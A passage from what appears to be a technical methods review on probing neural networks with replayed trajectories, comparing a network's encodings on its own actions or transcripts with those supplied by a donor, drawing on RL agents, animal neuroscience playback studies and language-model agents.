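A low likelihood does not always mean a poor fit. An untrained agent that chooses evenly among four actions gives every 20-step sequence a likelihood of about 10⁻¹², including the sequences it produces itself, so no donor's actions are more foreign to it than any others. The researcher should therefore compare the donor's actions with the checkpoint's own:

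G = mean log π(own actions) − mean log π(donor's actions)

The first mean comes from the checkpoint's own episodes and the second from the replay. The untrained agent's G is 0. If the second checkpoint gives each of its own actions a probability of 0.8, its G is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1 per step.

Some agents do not output probabilities. Schlegel and colleagues' control agents took the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random among all the actions. With three actions, the highest-valued one has a probability of 93% and each of the others 3%. The fit then depends almost entirely on how often the donor took the agent's highest-valued action, and it doesn't show whether another action had nearly the same estimated value.

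For language models, pₜ is the probability of each token that the donor wrote. The researcher should calculate it before applying any sampling rule that excludes unlikely tokens, because such a rule can give a donor's token a probability of zero. If the recording and the replay used different software, some of the apparent misfit may be numerical. Li and colleagues separate the two causes exactly by running the donor's weights in the replay software:

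log p_new − log q_donor = (log p_new − log p_donor) + (log p_donor − log q_donor)

Here p is a probability from the replay software, q is one from the recording software, and the subscripts show which weights produced it. The first bracket measures the change in weights, and the second measures the change in software.

Li and colleagues also use the effective sample size to detect when old data no longer suit a model. Each recorded token gets a weight w, its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the donor. For n tokens, the effective sample size as a share of the data is

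(Σw)² / (n Σw²)

The effective sample size, as a share of the token count, is 1 if all token weights are equal and close to 0 if a few tokens carry nearly all the weight. In one experiment, the donor was always the model's initial version. The share fell below one half after only 11 training steps, and reweighting the old data then no longer corrected the mismatch. The method used there generates new text from the current model instead. The one-half threshold comes from training, and a representation score might need a higher or lower one.

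An agent's recurrent state can be unfamiliar even when the donor's actions fit its policy at most steps. For example, the donor's actions may take the agent down a corridor it would never enter, after which both would choose to walk straight ahead. The lowest pₜ marks the turn into the corridor, and the later probabilities are high even though the agent's memory contains a turn it would not have made.

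If a researcher removes a run for one checkpoint, for example because it fits that checkpoint poorly, they have to remove it for all of them. Otherwise the checkpoints receive different inputs, and the comparison loses the control that replay was meant to provide.

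## Why fixed inputs can weaken or hide an encoding

Even if the replay code passes every check, a network can score lower on replayed inputs than when it acts for itself. Liu and Borisyuk warned of this, and it can happen in at least four ways. The donor's inputs may lie outside the range in which the network learned the encoding. Each input may be familiar, but together they may form a sequence the network never encounters when it acts for itself, so its memory drifts. The network may encode its own plan, which the donor's actions contradict. Or the variable may vary too little in the donor's record for its encoding to show in the score.

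### Unfamiliar inputs and unfamiliar memories

Suppose a unit encodes the distance d to the nearest wall as tanh(d/50), and the agent normally stays 10 to 50 units from a wall. Over that range, the activation rises from 0.20 to 0.76. If a donor crosses the middle of a large hall, 150 to 250 units from any wall, the activation rises only from 0.995 to 0.9999. The unit still responds to distance, but the change is less than a hundredth as large, and almost anything else that affects the unit will hide it. A unit that outputs zero for every negative input, as many do, can stop responding to distance altogether.

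To test whether unfamiliar observations weaken the encoding, a researcher can measure how far each replayed observation lies from the nearest one in the network's own recordings, group the steps by that distance and score each group. If unfamiliarity is the problem, the score stays normal on familiar steps and drops on unfamiliar ones. The score could also drop because some places are harder to encode. If the donor was a network, scoring it on the same groups helps check for this.

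A probe trained on the network's usual activations may also fail to decode the variable from unusual activations that still encode it. Training a new probe on half of the donor's episodes and testing it on the other half shows whether the activations contain the information.

Memory can drift even when every single observation is familiar. Let eₜ be the distance between the recurrent state and the states the network normally visits. In a simple model, each unfamiliar step adds an error δ, and the network carries over a fraction λ of the error it already had:

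eₜ = λeₜ₋₁ + δ

The error levels off at δ/(1 − λ), which is 10δ if λ is 0.9 and 100δ if λ is 0.99. Real networks are not this simple, but the model suggests that a network with a longer memory accumulates more error when it is given a history that its own policy didn't produce.

To test for drift, the researcher lets the network reach a point by itself, then forces the donor's actions and calculates the score after 1, 5, 20 and 50 forced steps. In a second branch from the same point, the network continues to choose its own actions, which shows how much the encoding fades with time anyway. An out-of-range view should lower the score immediately, and the score should recover soon after the view becomes familiar again. Drift should lower the score gradually, and the effect should outlast the steps that caused it.

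### A unit that encodes the intended turn

In this invented example, a coloured tile at the start of a corridor tells an agent which way to turn at the end. One unit encodes the network's planned turn, with an activation of −1 for left and +1 for right. The researcher records 100 episodes with the network in control and another 100 in which a donor chooses the turn by tossing a coin. The network receives the tile as input in both sets, so a given tile colour produces the same planned turn.

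| Unit's activation before the junction | Network acts: left | Network acts: right | Donor acts: left | Donor acts: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (intends left) | 50 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| +1 (intends right) | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The unit predicts every turn when the network acts, but only half of them when the donor acts, which is no better than guessing. Its correlation with the turn taken falls from 1 to 0 because the researcher is now comparing it with the donor's turn, which the network did not choose. The unit still encodes the network's intention exactly as before.

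If the donor agrees with the network in a fraction q of the episodes, the correlation is 2q − 1, so a donor that agrees in three out of four episodes gives a correlation of 0.5. This can create a false trend across training, because a checkpoint's agreement with the donor changes as its preferences change. A donor that always did the opposite would give a correlation of −1, and a newly trained probe could then predict every turn by predicting the opposite of the network's plan.

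The researcher can test this by changing the label. At the junction, each episode can be labelled with the turn to which the network gave the higher probability, and the unit will match all 100 labels. Earlier in the corridor, the most likely action is to walk forward, so the researcher has to stop the replay, let the network finish the episode, and use the turn it takes as the label, as in the relabelling proposed for the shortcut maze. The analysis should include only steps before the forced turn, since the network may form a new plan once it is in the wrong arm.

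Relabelling can also make the result trivial. The network computes its action probabilities from its last layer, so a probe on that layer can always find the next action. Predicting the turn ten steps ahead is much better evidence of a plan. The network may also have no settled plan. If it turns right at the junction with a probability of 60%, whatever happened earlier, no probe can be expected to predict its turn more than 60% of the time, even in an on-policy recording.

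### Too little variation

Suppose a unit's activation equals the agent's distance from a wall plus an unrelated component with a variance of 1, which comes from other things the unit responds to. On the network's own routes, distance has a variance of 9, so it explains 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variance in the unit's activation. On the routes of a donor that keeps to the middle of the corridor, distance might have a variance of only 0.25. It then explains 0.25/(0.25 + 1), or 20%, of the variance in activation, although the unit responds to distance exactly as before.

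The researcher can check whether the narrow range of distances explains the low score by selecting steps from the network's own recording so that distances vary as little as they do in the donor's. If the probe's score on those steps also drops to about 20%, the narrow range is enough to explain the result. The researcher can also report the probe's error in units of distance. If the average distance is the same in both recordings, a linear probe trained on the network's own routes has a typical error of 0.95 units on those routes and 0.90 on the donor's, so the errors give no sign that the encoding was lost.

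Subsampling cannot help when the variable never changes. If the tile is green in every replayed episode, the recording contains no evidence about whether the network distinguishes green from purple. The researcher then needs another donor or hand-built inputs.

### Playing an animal's experience back to it

Neuroscientists have directly compared playback with active control, often in the same cells. They call the setup a closed loop when the animal's actions determine what it senses and an open loop when the two are independent (Thurley, 2022, *Naturalistic neuroscience and virtual reality*).

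Ahrens, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Two-photon calcium imaging during fictive navigation in virtual environments*, used zebrafish larvae, which are transparent enough for a microscope to record neurons throughout the brain. They paralysed the fish, read its intended swimming from the motor nerves in its tail, and moved a display beneath it to match. After five minutes of virtual navigation, they replayed the same display to the same fish. One forebrain neuron responded identically both times. Two others still followed the display, but with different strength. The activity of a hindbrain neuron that tracked swimming changed considerably during the replay because the fish swam differently, often more vigorously. These are individual examples, and the paper does not report how many neurons fell into each group.

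A change in swimming makes such differences hard to interpret. Diamanti, Reddy and colleagues (2021) faced a similar problem in *Spatial modulation of visual responses arises in cortex with active navigation*. A mouse ran on a treadmill through a virtual corridor whose two halves looked the same. A neuron that responds only to the image should fire equally in both halves, so any difference must reflect something else, such as the mouse's position. The researchers divided the difference between the two responses by their sum to measure this effect. They then played the video back regardless of what the mouse did, and separated replays during which it ran from those during which it rested.

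| Where they recorded | Mouse during replay | Index when the mouse was in control | Index during replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalamic input to the visual cortex | Running | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Thalamic input to the visual cortex | Resting | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Primary visual cortex | Running | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Primary visual cortex | Resting | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Higher visual areas | Running | 0.40 | 0.27 |
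| Higher visual areas | Resting | 0.34 | 0.11 |

An index of 0.38 means the neuron responded about 2.2 times as strongly in one half as in the other, and 0.18 means about 1.4 times. Most of the loss in the primary visual cortex occurred only when the mouse rested, so it probably reflects the animal's state more than the broken link between running and vision. The higher areas lost about a third of their position coding even in running mice, but their average activity did not change significantly, so a researcher who checked only average activity would have missed the loss.

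Playback can even reverse the correlation between neural activity and behavior. *Antipsychotic drugs selectively decorrelate long-range interactions in deep cortical layers* reports that, in posterior areas of the mouse cortex, the activity of one class of deep-layer neurons correlated negatively with running speed when the mouse controlled the visual flow and positively when it did not. Recordings that included neurons of all kinds showed no comparable difference, so averaging over the whole population hid the reversal.

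The retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, showed a larger loss. According to *Representation of visual landmarks in retrosplenial cortex*, average responses fell from 0.17 to 0.059 when a virtual corridor moved past the animals by itself. The error in decoding their position roughly doubled on short trials and more than tripled on long ones. But the corridor moved at one of two constant speeds and the animals received no rewards, so the inputs changed as well as the animals' control over them.

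In *Sensorimotor integration enhances temperature stimulus processing* (Anderson, Costabile and colleagues, 2025), one group of zebrafish swam through warm and cool patches created by a laser. Each fish in a second group received the temperature record of a donor fish in the first. The temperature changed by 0.15°C during a typical swim in the first group and by 0.08°C in the second, where the changes no longer coincided with the fish's own movements. The two groups swam in much the same way overall, but temperature had a stronger influence on when a fish swam if the fish controlled the temperature. This result concerns behaviour and doesn't show whether neurons encoded temperature less strongly in the second group.

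### Moving the eyes and being carried

Animals also choose their inputs by moving their eyes. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (Ito, Joana and colleagues, 2022) reports recordings from 217 neurons in the primary visual cortex of two monkeys. The researchers flashed a natural scene while the monkey held its gaze still, then let it look around the same scene. The flash activated 116 neurons, while 187 responded when the monkey's gaze landed on a new spot. Almost all the neurons that responded to the flash also responded during free viewing.

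The eye movements brought different parts of the scene into view, so this was not a replay. The monkeys tended to look at objects, which had higher contrast than whatever was at the centre of the screen. Ito and colleagues argue that contrast cannot explain the whole difference, partly because neurons that responded in both conditions fired no more strongly after an eye movement. The amount of data might explain some of it. Each trial had one flash but an average of 14 or 18 pauses of the gaze, depending on the monkey, and the larger number makes a weak response easier to detect.

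*A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior* describes a passive-transport experiment in which Dayawansa and colleagues carried rats on a moving platform along two routes that shared a central section. When the rats could run on a treadmill at the platform's speed, 85.2% of the place cells active in the shared section fired differently depending on the route. This difference disappeared when the treadmill was stopped, although the platform followed the same routes. The difference therefore depended on running, even though the platform determined the route in both cases.

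Grid cells, which fire at many points in a hexagonal pattern across an area, can lose that pattern when an animal is carried instead of moving itself. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Grid Cells in the Medial Entorhinal Cortex Encode Past Paths*, recorded the same cells while mice explored an arena and while a motorised car drove them around it at a similar average speed, covering a similar area. In cells whose pattern best matched where the mouse had recently been, the score for hexagonal firing dropped from 0.86 to about zero, while tuning to head direction more than doubled. Liu and colleagues caution that the car changed several things at once, including motor commands, feedback from the muscles and signals from the balance organs.

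In their comparison with darkness, the hexagonal pattern also collapsed, but pairs of cells that had been active together in the light tended to stay active together. During transport, this correspondence was no better than chance. A researcher who finds that an encoding disappears during replay can check whether the correlations between units persist. If they do, the network may have kept its internal code but lost the code's link to position.

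The human evidence is weaker. In *Failure to detect entorhinal grid-like signals*, Kransberg, Bråthen and colleagues (2026) scanned 110 people while moving them through a virtual room along fixed paths. They did not find the pattern that earlier studies had linked to grid cells, in which brain activity rises and falls with every 60 degrees of movement direction. Inattention probably does not explain the result in the younger participants, who remembered an average of 6.4 out of seven object locations. The researchers used passive movement partly so that everyone would follow identical paths, and someone studying an artificial agent might choose replay for the same reason. But the experiment had no group that navigated actively, so it cannot establish that passive movement removed the signal.

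### Why replay changes a noisy brain

Buckley and Toyoizumi (2018), in *A theory of how active behavior stabilises neural activity*, explain how identical sensory input can produce different activity. Their model describes the brain by a single number B, which decays over a time τ and receives random internal noise ξ with variance σ². Leaving out events that the animal did not cause, the three conditions are

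no feedback: dB/dt = −B/τ + ξ

active control: dB/dt = −B/τ + wB + ξ

replay: dB_replay/dt = −B_replay/τ + wB_active + ξ_replay

The term wB is the sensory feedback from the animal's own movement. It is added, so the feedback is negative when w is negative. For example, when a fish is holding its place against a current, a rise in activity makes it swim, which slows the apparent drift of the riverbed and brings the activity back down. In replay, the fish receives the feedback from the earlier run, wB_active, while its brain generates new noise.

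The variance of B measures how much the activity fluctuates:

V_none = σ²τ/2

V_active = V_none / (1 − wτ)

V_replay = V_active + V_none · 2wτ/(wτ − 2)

With the values in the paper's simulations, τ = 1.05 and w = −0.5, the variance is 66% of its no-feedback level under active control and 107% during replay. Under active control, the feedback damps each random fluctuation. The replayed feedback responds to fluctuations from the earlier run, so it cannot damp the new ones and adds some variation of its own. With moderate positive feedback, activity would instead fluctuate most under active control.

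Buckley and Toyoizumi tested the model on recordings from an earlier virtual-swimming experiment in fish. As the model predicts, slow fluctuations were smaller when the fish had control than during replay, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.046). The feedback they estimated for each neuron also predicted how much control suppressed its fluctuations, with a rank correlation of 0.39. The fish swam more when they had control, but this does not explain the suppression, because more swimming went with larger slow fluctuations.

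### How far this applies to artificial networks

The model also shows why an artificial network behaves differently. If the noise in the replay is the same as in the original run, subtracting the equation for active control from the one for replay leaves

d(B_replay − B_active)/dt = −(B_replay − B_active)/τ

When a deterministic network is replayed its own complete record, its activations match the original run if both start from the same state, and any difference fades if they don't. Such a replay therefore cannot weaken an encoding, and the animal experiments give no estimate of how much a score should drop in an artificial agent. A resting mouse differs from a running one in arousal and in the signals from its muscles, and most networks have nothing equivalent. The closest counterpart is the previous action, in networks that receive it as an input.

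The effect of a mismatch does carry over, and a mismatch arises when the record comes from a donor. Suppose a wall-following agent is about to turn away because it is too close to the wall. If it were in control, its next observation would show the wall receding. In a donor's record, the wall recedes at the point where the donor turned, so the network's next input may not correct the error recorded in its memory. Animal studies suggest that such mismatches matter. Thurley notes that place cells behave abnormally in virtual-reality setups where signals from the balance organs and the eyes conflict, but normally in some setups that let the animal turn its body.

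### When the lower score is right

Much neural activity follows the stimulus whether or not the animal controls it. In Diamanti and colleagues' mice, the thalamic input became less active during replay, especially at rest, but it responded about equally to the two matching halves of the corridor whether or not the mouse was in control. *Hippocampal spatial view cells for memory and navigation* describes cells in monkeys that respond to the place the animal is looking at, and do so similarly whether it walks or sits still and looks around. But the monkey still moves its own eyes, so its viewing is not purely passive.

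An apparent effect of control can also have a simpler cause. Earlier studies had found neurons in the mouse visual cortex that fired when visual flow suddenly stopped while the mouse was running, and interpreted this as detecting a mismatch between movement and vision. Muzzu and Saleem (2021), in *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, showed mice stripes that moved independently of their running and occasionally stopped. About 60% of 1,019 neurons responded reliably. The neurons that fired more at the stop mostly preferred still or slow-moving stripes, and running amplified their responses. By the earlier criteria, 13% of the neurons would have counted as mismatch detectors, although the mice had never controlled the stripes.

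In their reply to critics, *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex* (2023), Muzzu and Saleem point out that the original definition compared running animals in control with stationary animals watching a replay, so running and control changed together. They accept that true mismatch neurons may exist, but such neurons should respond more strongly under active control than when the animal runs while watching a replay.

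Sometimes an encoding disappears because it was only a correlation, as in the Frozen T-Maze, where location took the place of a signal that the agent no longer used. Suppose a unit counts steps and the agent always reaches a door on step 20, so the count perfectly predicts the distance to the door. If a researcher holds the agent still for three steps, every later prediction is three steps off. The unit never encoded distance, so the replay has not damaged a code for it.

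Experiments on place cells have used small disturbances to find out what the cells track. *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* describes one in which researchers moved the walls of a box and the cells' preferred locations moved only about half as far. In another, researchers moved walls along a track while rats ran on it, and the cells switched between following external cues and the distance travelled. Both results are consistent with a spatial code, but they rule out one that depends on a single cue.

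A researcher can do something similar with action replay by randomly changing 1%, then 5%, then 20% of an agent's own actions. If the encoding is of a plan, the labels must come from what the network would do next. The researcher then makes the same kind of random changes while the agent acts for itself. If the agent still succeeds almost every time at a rate of change that removes the encoding, its success probably does not depend on that encoding.

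## Language-model agents: own transcripts and supplied transcripts

For a language-model agent, a trajectory is a transcript in which the model's reasoning, messages and tool calls alternate with user messages and tool outputs. A tool call is a structured request to run a command, read a file or search the web. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and adds its output to the transcript, and the model continues from there. A typical coding task takes 30 to 50 turns, according to LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026).

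If the model writes 150 tokens per turn and each tool output has 1,000, the model writes only 13% of the transcript, so a score averaged over every token mainly reflects how the network processes tool output.

Results can depend heavily on which tokens the researcher records. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked a model to imagine the scene in a caption. They then measured how closely the similarities among its hidden states matched those in an image model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The match was 0.410 for states averaged over the tokens the model generated and 0.184 for states averaged over the prompt. The generated text also adds content to the caption, so the gap may not arise because the model wrote the tokens itself, but it is a good reason to score the model's own tokens separately.

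### How a supplied transcript differs

In a supplied transcript, a donor wrote the turns marked as the model's. The donor may explain each command, where the model would run it without comment. It may spend ten turns on a theory of the bug that the model would have rejected at once. It may format its tool calls differently, for example with spaces after the colons.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested how much an inherited transcript matters in long coding runs. One model worked on a software problem for a while, and then a stronger or weaker model took over. The new model always received the edited files, and it received either the full transcript or none of it. The researchers compared the results with the gap in success rate between the weaker and the stronger model working alone. The percentages show how much of that gap each handover recovered:

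| Who took over | Claude, full transcript | Claude, files only | GPT, full transcript | GPT, files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 47% | 64% | 36% | 84% |
| Weaker model | 50% | 28% | 79% | 53% |

The files at the handover were the same in both conditions, so the transcript must have caused the difference. It made the stronger models do worse and the weaker ones do better. This suggests that the transcript's content mattered, since stronger models produce transcripts with better reasoning and fewer mistakes. The experiment does not isolate the effect of authorship, and it measured success and cost, not activations.

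### Lower entropy on the model's own text

G. and Lindsey came closer to isolating authorship by studying how confidently models predict the next token. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability p to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy of this distribution measures the model's uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and about 0.69 nats if two tokens have half each.

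Chat-trained models had three to four times lower entropy on their own output than on other text. In some of the comparisons behind this finding, the texts differed in more than who wrote them. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text, which also differs in subject, style and formatting.

A comparison of five models controls for most of this. Each model answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and then processed all five sets of answers, formatted as its own turns. Every model had its lowest average entropy on the answers it had written. If one model had simply written more predictable text, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

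The gap was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters but reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. A researcher who tests a replay method on a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that the author of a transcript does not matter.

The gap also changes during training. OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints, had no gap before chat training. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, the gap appeared only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text in the user's turn and text with no chat formatting, and reinforcement learning then widened it. If a researcher replays one donor's transcript through all four checkpoints, a falling score might therefore mean that an encoding weakened, or only that the later checkpoints react more strongly to text from another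 source.

G. and Lindsey call the effect implicit recognition, but they leave open how it arises. A model's own answers follow its usual phrasing, so they may keep producing contexts in which its next token is easy to predict. If so, the effect may not require the network to represent authorship.

### Different directions for the same quantity

G. and Lindsey sorted hidden states by the entropy of the next prediction and, separately, by the surprise of the latest token. Surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. They averaged the states within each range of values, and the averages traced an ordered curve for each measure. They compared the directions of these curves using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

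The directions in a base model reading web text were almost perpendicular to those in a chat-trained model processing its own answers. But this comparison changes the model, the formatting and the author of the text all at once. As a control, the researchers kept the chat-trained model and conversation format fixed and replaced only the assistant's turns with text from a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The directions for the model's own turns and the replacement turns were still nearly perpendicular.

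Perpendicular directions can make a probe trained on one kind of transcript fail on the other, as a probe can on any unfamiliar activations. Suppose entropy s moves the hidden state along direction v in supplied text, so the state is c + sv, where c is constant. A linear probe with weights w then gives

w · (c + sv) = w · c + s(w · v)

If the researcher trained the probe on the model's own text, w may be perpendicular to v. The last term is then zero, so the probe's output does not change with entropy, although the hidden state still encodes entropy.

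Noise can also make two estimates of the same direction look perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the method found similarities between 0.33 and 0.74 for every quantity except one when the base and chat-trained models both processed web text. Another limitation is that the swapped turns came from a single small model, whose text may differ in quality as well as authorship. Turns from a model of similar size would be a better test.

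### Which directions affect the output

A probe can find information that the network does not use. G. and Lindsey tested for this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering towards high surprise raised output entropy, and steering towards low surprise reduced it. Steering along the entropy directions barely changed output entropy, moving it by only 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text over a range of 0.93 nats. The tests used different strengths and layers, so the effect sizes are not strictly comparable, but only the surprise directions had a substantial causal effect.

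The researchers also measured how one token changes the uncertainty about the next. If H is the entropy before the token, S is its surprise and ΔH is the change in entropy, the results roughly fit

ΔH/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

The sensitivity a was similar with and without chat formatting. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chat, so in chat entropy tended to fall even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

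When a model samples from its full distribution, the surprise S equals the entropy H on average. A transcript written by a donor can be more or less surprising to the model than the model's own text. For example, if the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, H is 0.33 nats. A donor that always writes the likely token produces a surprise of 0.11 nats, and one that always writes the unlikely token produces 2.30 nats.

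### Text that contradicts the model's plan

In the haggis experiment described earlier, the researchers placed the same opening text, called a prefill, after either an open prompt or a prompt about the prefill's specific topic. In all eight subject areas, the chat-trained model had higher entropy over the rest of the answer when the prefill followed the open prompt. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite result, but the figure, its caption and the abstract all give higher entropy after the open prompt.

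G. and Lindsey attribute the increase to a conflict with a topic the model had already settled on. In 50 free answers to each open prompt, the chat-trained model concentrated on far fewer topics than the base model. The open prompt is also less specific, which could itself leave more uncertainty about the answer. But the base model had lower entropy after the open prompt, so a less specific prompt does not necessarily produce the increase on its own.

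The researchers also told the model that its answer might contain a prefill and asked whether it did. They then replaced the stored attention data for the user's message with data from the matching specific prompt, so that the stored topic agreed with the prefill. Before the replacement, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" ranged from 0.56 to 0.99 across five subject areas. Afterwards it was below 0.01 in four of them and 0.16 in the fifth. Changing only the part of the data along the entropy and surprise directions did not affect the verdict. Asking a model whether it wrote a transcript is therefore a poor test of whether the transcript's source affects the model's entropy.

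*LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) showed that a model's activations can reveal whether the model or a human wrote a text. Four models wrote one- or two-sentence summaries of news articles. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each model's average activations to distinguish its summaries from human ones. When the input did not include the article, the classifier ranked a random model summary above a random human one at least 98.6% of the time, even for a model with 1 billion parameters.

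This is consistent with the missing entropy gap near 2 billion parameters, because the classifier had labelled examples and could use any difference in style, whether or not it affected the model's confidence. The classifier also compared model text only with human text, so it may detect machine writing in general. A researcher choosing between donor models would need to know whether it can tell one model's text from another's.

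### A factuality probe that reverses during a conversation

A study of factuality suggests the opposite. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google, to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They supplied both answers to each question and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". The training data included a conversation in which the user asked for the opposite of every true answer, so the probes could not succeed just by predicting which answer the model would give.

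If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the factual and non-factual answers, then

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

A positive margin means the probe scores the factual answers higher overall. If it gives the factual answer to one question a score of 2 and the other answer −1, that question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question adds −3.

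The researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly stable, but it turned negative for questions about the topic of each conversation. The accuracy of the model's answers changed in a similar way:

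| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues then repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies. They changed the user's messages as little as Gemma's replies allowed. The margin again reversed for questions about consciousness, which they describe as a qualitatively similar result.

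The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. The researchers could not separate the effect of size from the smallest model's weaker grasp of context. Long science-fiction stories also moved the margin much less than the conversations did, even though the story appeared in the model's turn. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this is because a conversation gives the model a role to play, while a story is openly fictional.

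### Reconciling the results

The entropy and factuality results are compatible because they concern different variables. Entropy and surprise are calculated from the model's predictions, so they are likely to change when another author's wording replaces the model's. Factuality concerns the content of an answer, and a conversation about consciousness can have much the same content whoever writes the model's lines. A supplied transcript may therefore be adequate for studying how a topic affects a factuality probe but misleading for studying the model's confidence.

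The evidence that authorship matters little for factuality comes from one conversation with one model. The reversal appeared in both versions, but the margins may have differed in size. Even in the version with Gemma's own replies, the researchers supplied the final question and both answers, only one of which Gemma would probably have given itself. The comparison therefore varies only who wrote the earlier replies, and can't show whether it matters who wrote the answer at which the activations were recorded.

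Neither study tested long runs with tools. G. and Lindsey say they do not know how the entropy effect behaves when a model's text alternates with tool outputs and files, and recent research on agents has not answered this question. *REVEAL* (2026), a paper on steering tool-using agents, surveys studies that read hidden states to predict whether a run will fail or whether the model needs a tool, but it describes no comparison of a model's own transcripts with supplied ones.

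*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses stored transcripts throughout. The researchers passed each transcript through a frozen model and trained probes to find the step that caused the run to fail. Stored transcripts suit this purpose because the model's task is to analyse a finished run. But a successful probe would not show that a model encodes its own mistake while making it.

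*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) provides indirect evidence that the source of the text matters. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Replacing web text in the oracle's training data with reasoning written by the model under study raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance. The improvement was modest and may not be due to authorship, since reasoning also differs from web text in other ways.

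Researchers could test the effect of wording directly on long runs by keeping the model's tool calls and replacing only the prose around them with another model's paraphrase. The plan and the tool outputs would then stay the same. In a separate test, they could replace the plan. If the score changed only when the plan was replaced, another model's wording would be an unlikely cause.

### Preparing a transcript for replay

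Preparation starts with the chat template, which combines separate messages into one sequence and adds markers to show whose turn it is. The researcher should use the exact template from the original run and put a donor's turns in the assistant's role, because entropy depends on the role as well as the author. Small errors are easy to make. LMSYS points out that Qwen3 stops writing at the marker that ends its turn, but its template adds a line break after that marker. If the model wrote a tool call without spaces, software may also add them when it parses the call and rebuilds the prompt.

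Next, the researcher should fix the tokens by saving their IDs, as with any replay, because text that the model wrote as "Hel" and "lo" usually converts back to the single token "Hello". vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes a server setting that returns the exact IDs of both prompt and response. If the donor uses a different vocabulary, its IDs don't work for the model under study, so the researcher has to convert the donor's text once with that model's tokenizer and give every checkpoint the resulting IDs.

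After this conversion, the donor's transcript contains only standard splits, while the model's own may contain unusual ones such as "Hel" and "lo". Converting the model's own transcript in the same way and replaying it a second time shows whether this small difference affects the score.

The default chat templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 remove any reasoning that comes before the latest user message. Some harnesses put terminal output in user messages, so each new output can cause the template to remove more of the model's reasoning. If the researcher turns off this removal before the run, a single pass through the finished transcript can reproduce what the model received at every turn.

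If the template did remove reasoning during the run, the researcher has to replay each turn separately, from the prompt the model received at the time, instead of using a single pass. The reasoning in turn 9 was present while the model wrote turn 9 but may have been missing when it wrote turn 10. Restoring it for turn 10 would then give the model information it did not have when it acted. Turns also need separate replay when a harness summarises or shortens earlier ones, which NVIDIA's guide to training such agents, *On-Policy Corrections*, lists as another cause of mismatch.

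Some donor models do not reveal all their reasoning. *AgentBaton* (2026), a study of handovers between models, gives GPT-5.6 Sol as an example and suggests that the missing text may limit what the next model can use. If the model's own transcripts include reasoning and the donor's do not, a difference in activations may come from the missing text. A donor that reveals all its reasoning is a better choice. Removing the reasoning from both transcripts makes them more alike, but the model's own transcript then no longer reproduces the original run.

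The researcher should also inspect the exact input that reaches the model, because software can add text that does not appear in the transcript viewer. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some models disown supplied turns when asked who wrote them. In one test, the evaluation software had added hidden tags containing message identifiers to some supplied turns. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the text. On chat logs, its attribution rate was 10% without the tags and 34% with them.

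LMSYS describes an automatic check for such errors. It splits the stored and rebuilt transcripts at the turn markers, confirms that the markers match, and compares the text between them. The check ignores differences in how the same text is split into tokens, which is reasonable when looking for template errors. But for an exact replay of a model's own transcript, every token ID should match.

Finally, the researcher should report the surprise of each token in the assistant's turns, with separate figures for reasoning, messages and tool calls. This is the earlier check of how well a donor fits, so it needs the same comparison with the model's own transcripts. An average can again hide the worst step. For example, a turn with 200 tokens at 0.1 nats and one at 8 nats has a mean of 0.14 nats, although the model gave the 8-nat token a probability of about 0.0003. If that token is the name of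 the tool, the donor may have taken an action that the model would almost never take.

Surprise calculations must include the entire preceding transcript. Ardoin and colleagues found that average surprise separated Llama-3.1-8B's summaries from human ones almost perfectly when the input included the original article, but no better than chance when the article was left out.

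## How to compare the two recordings and decide what they show

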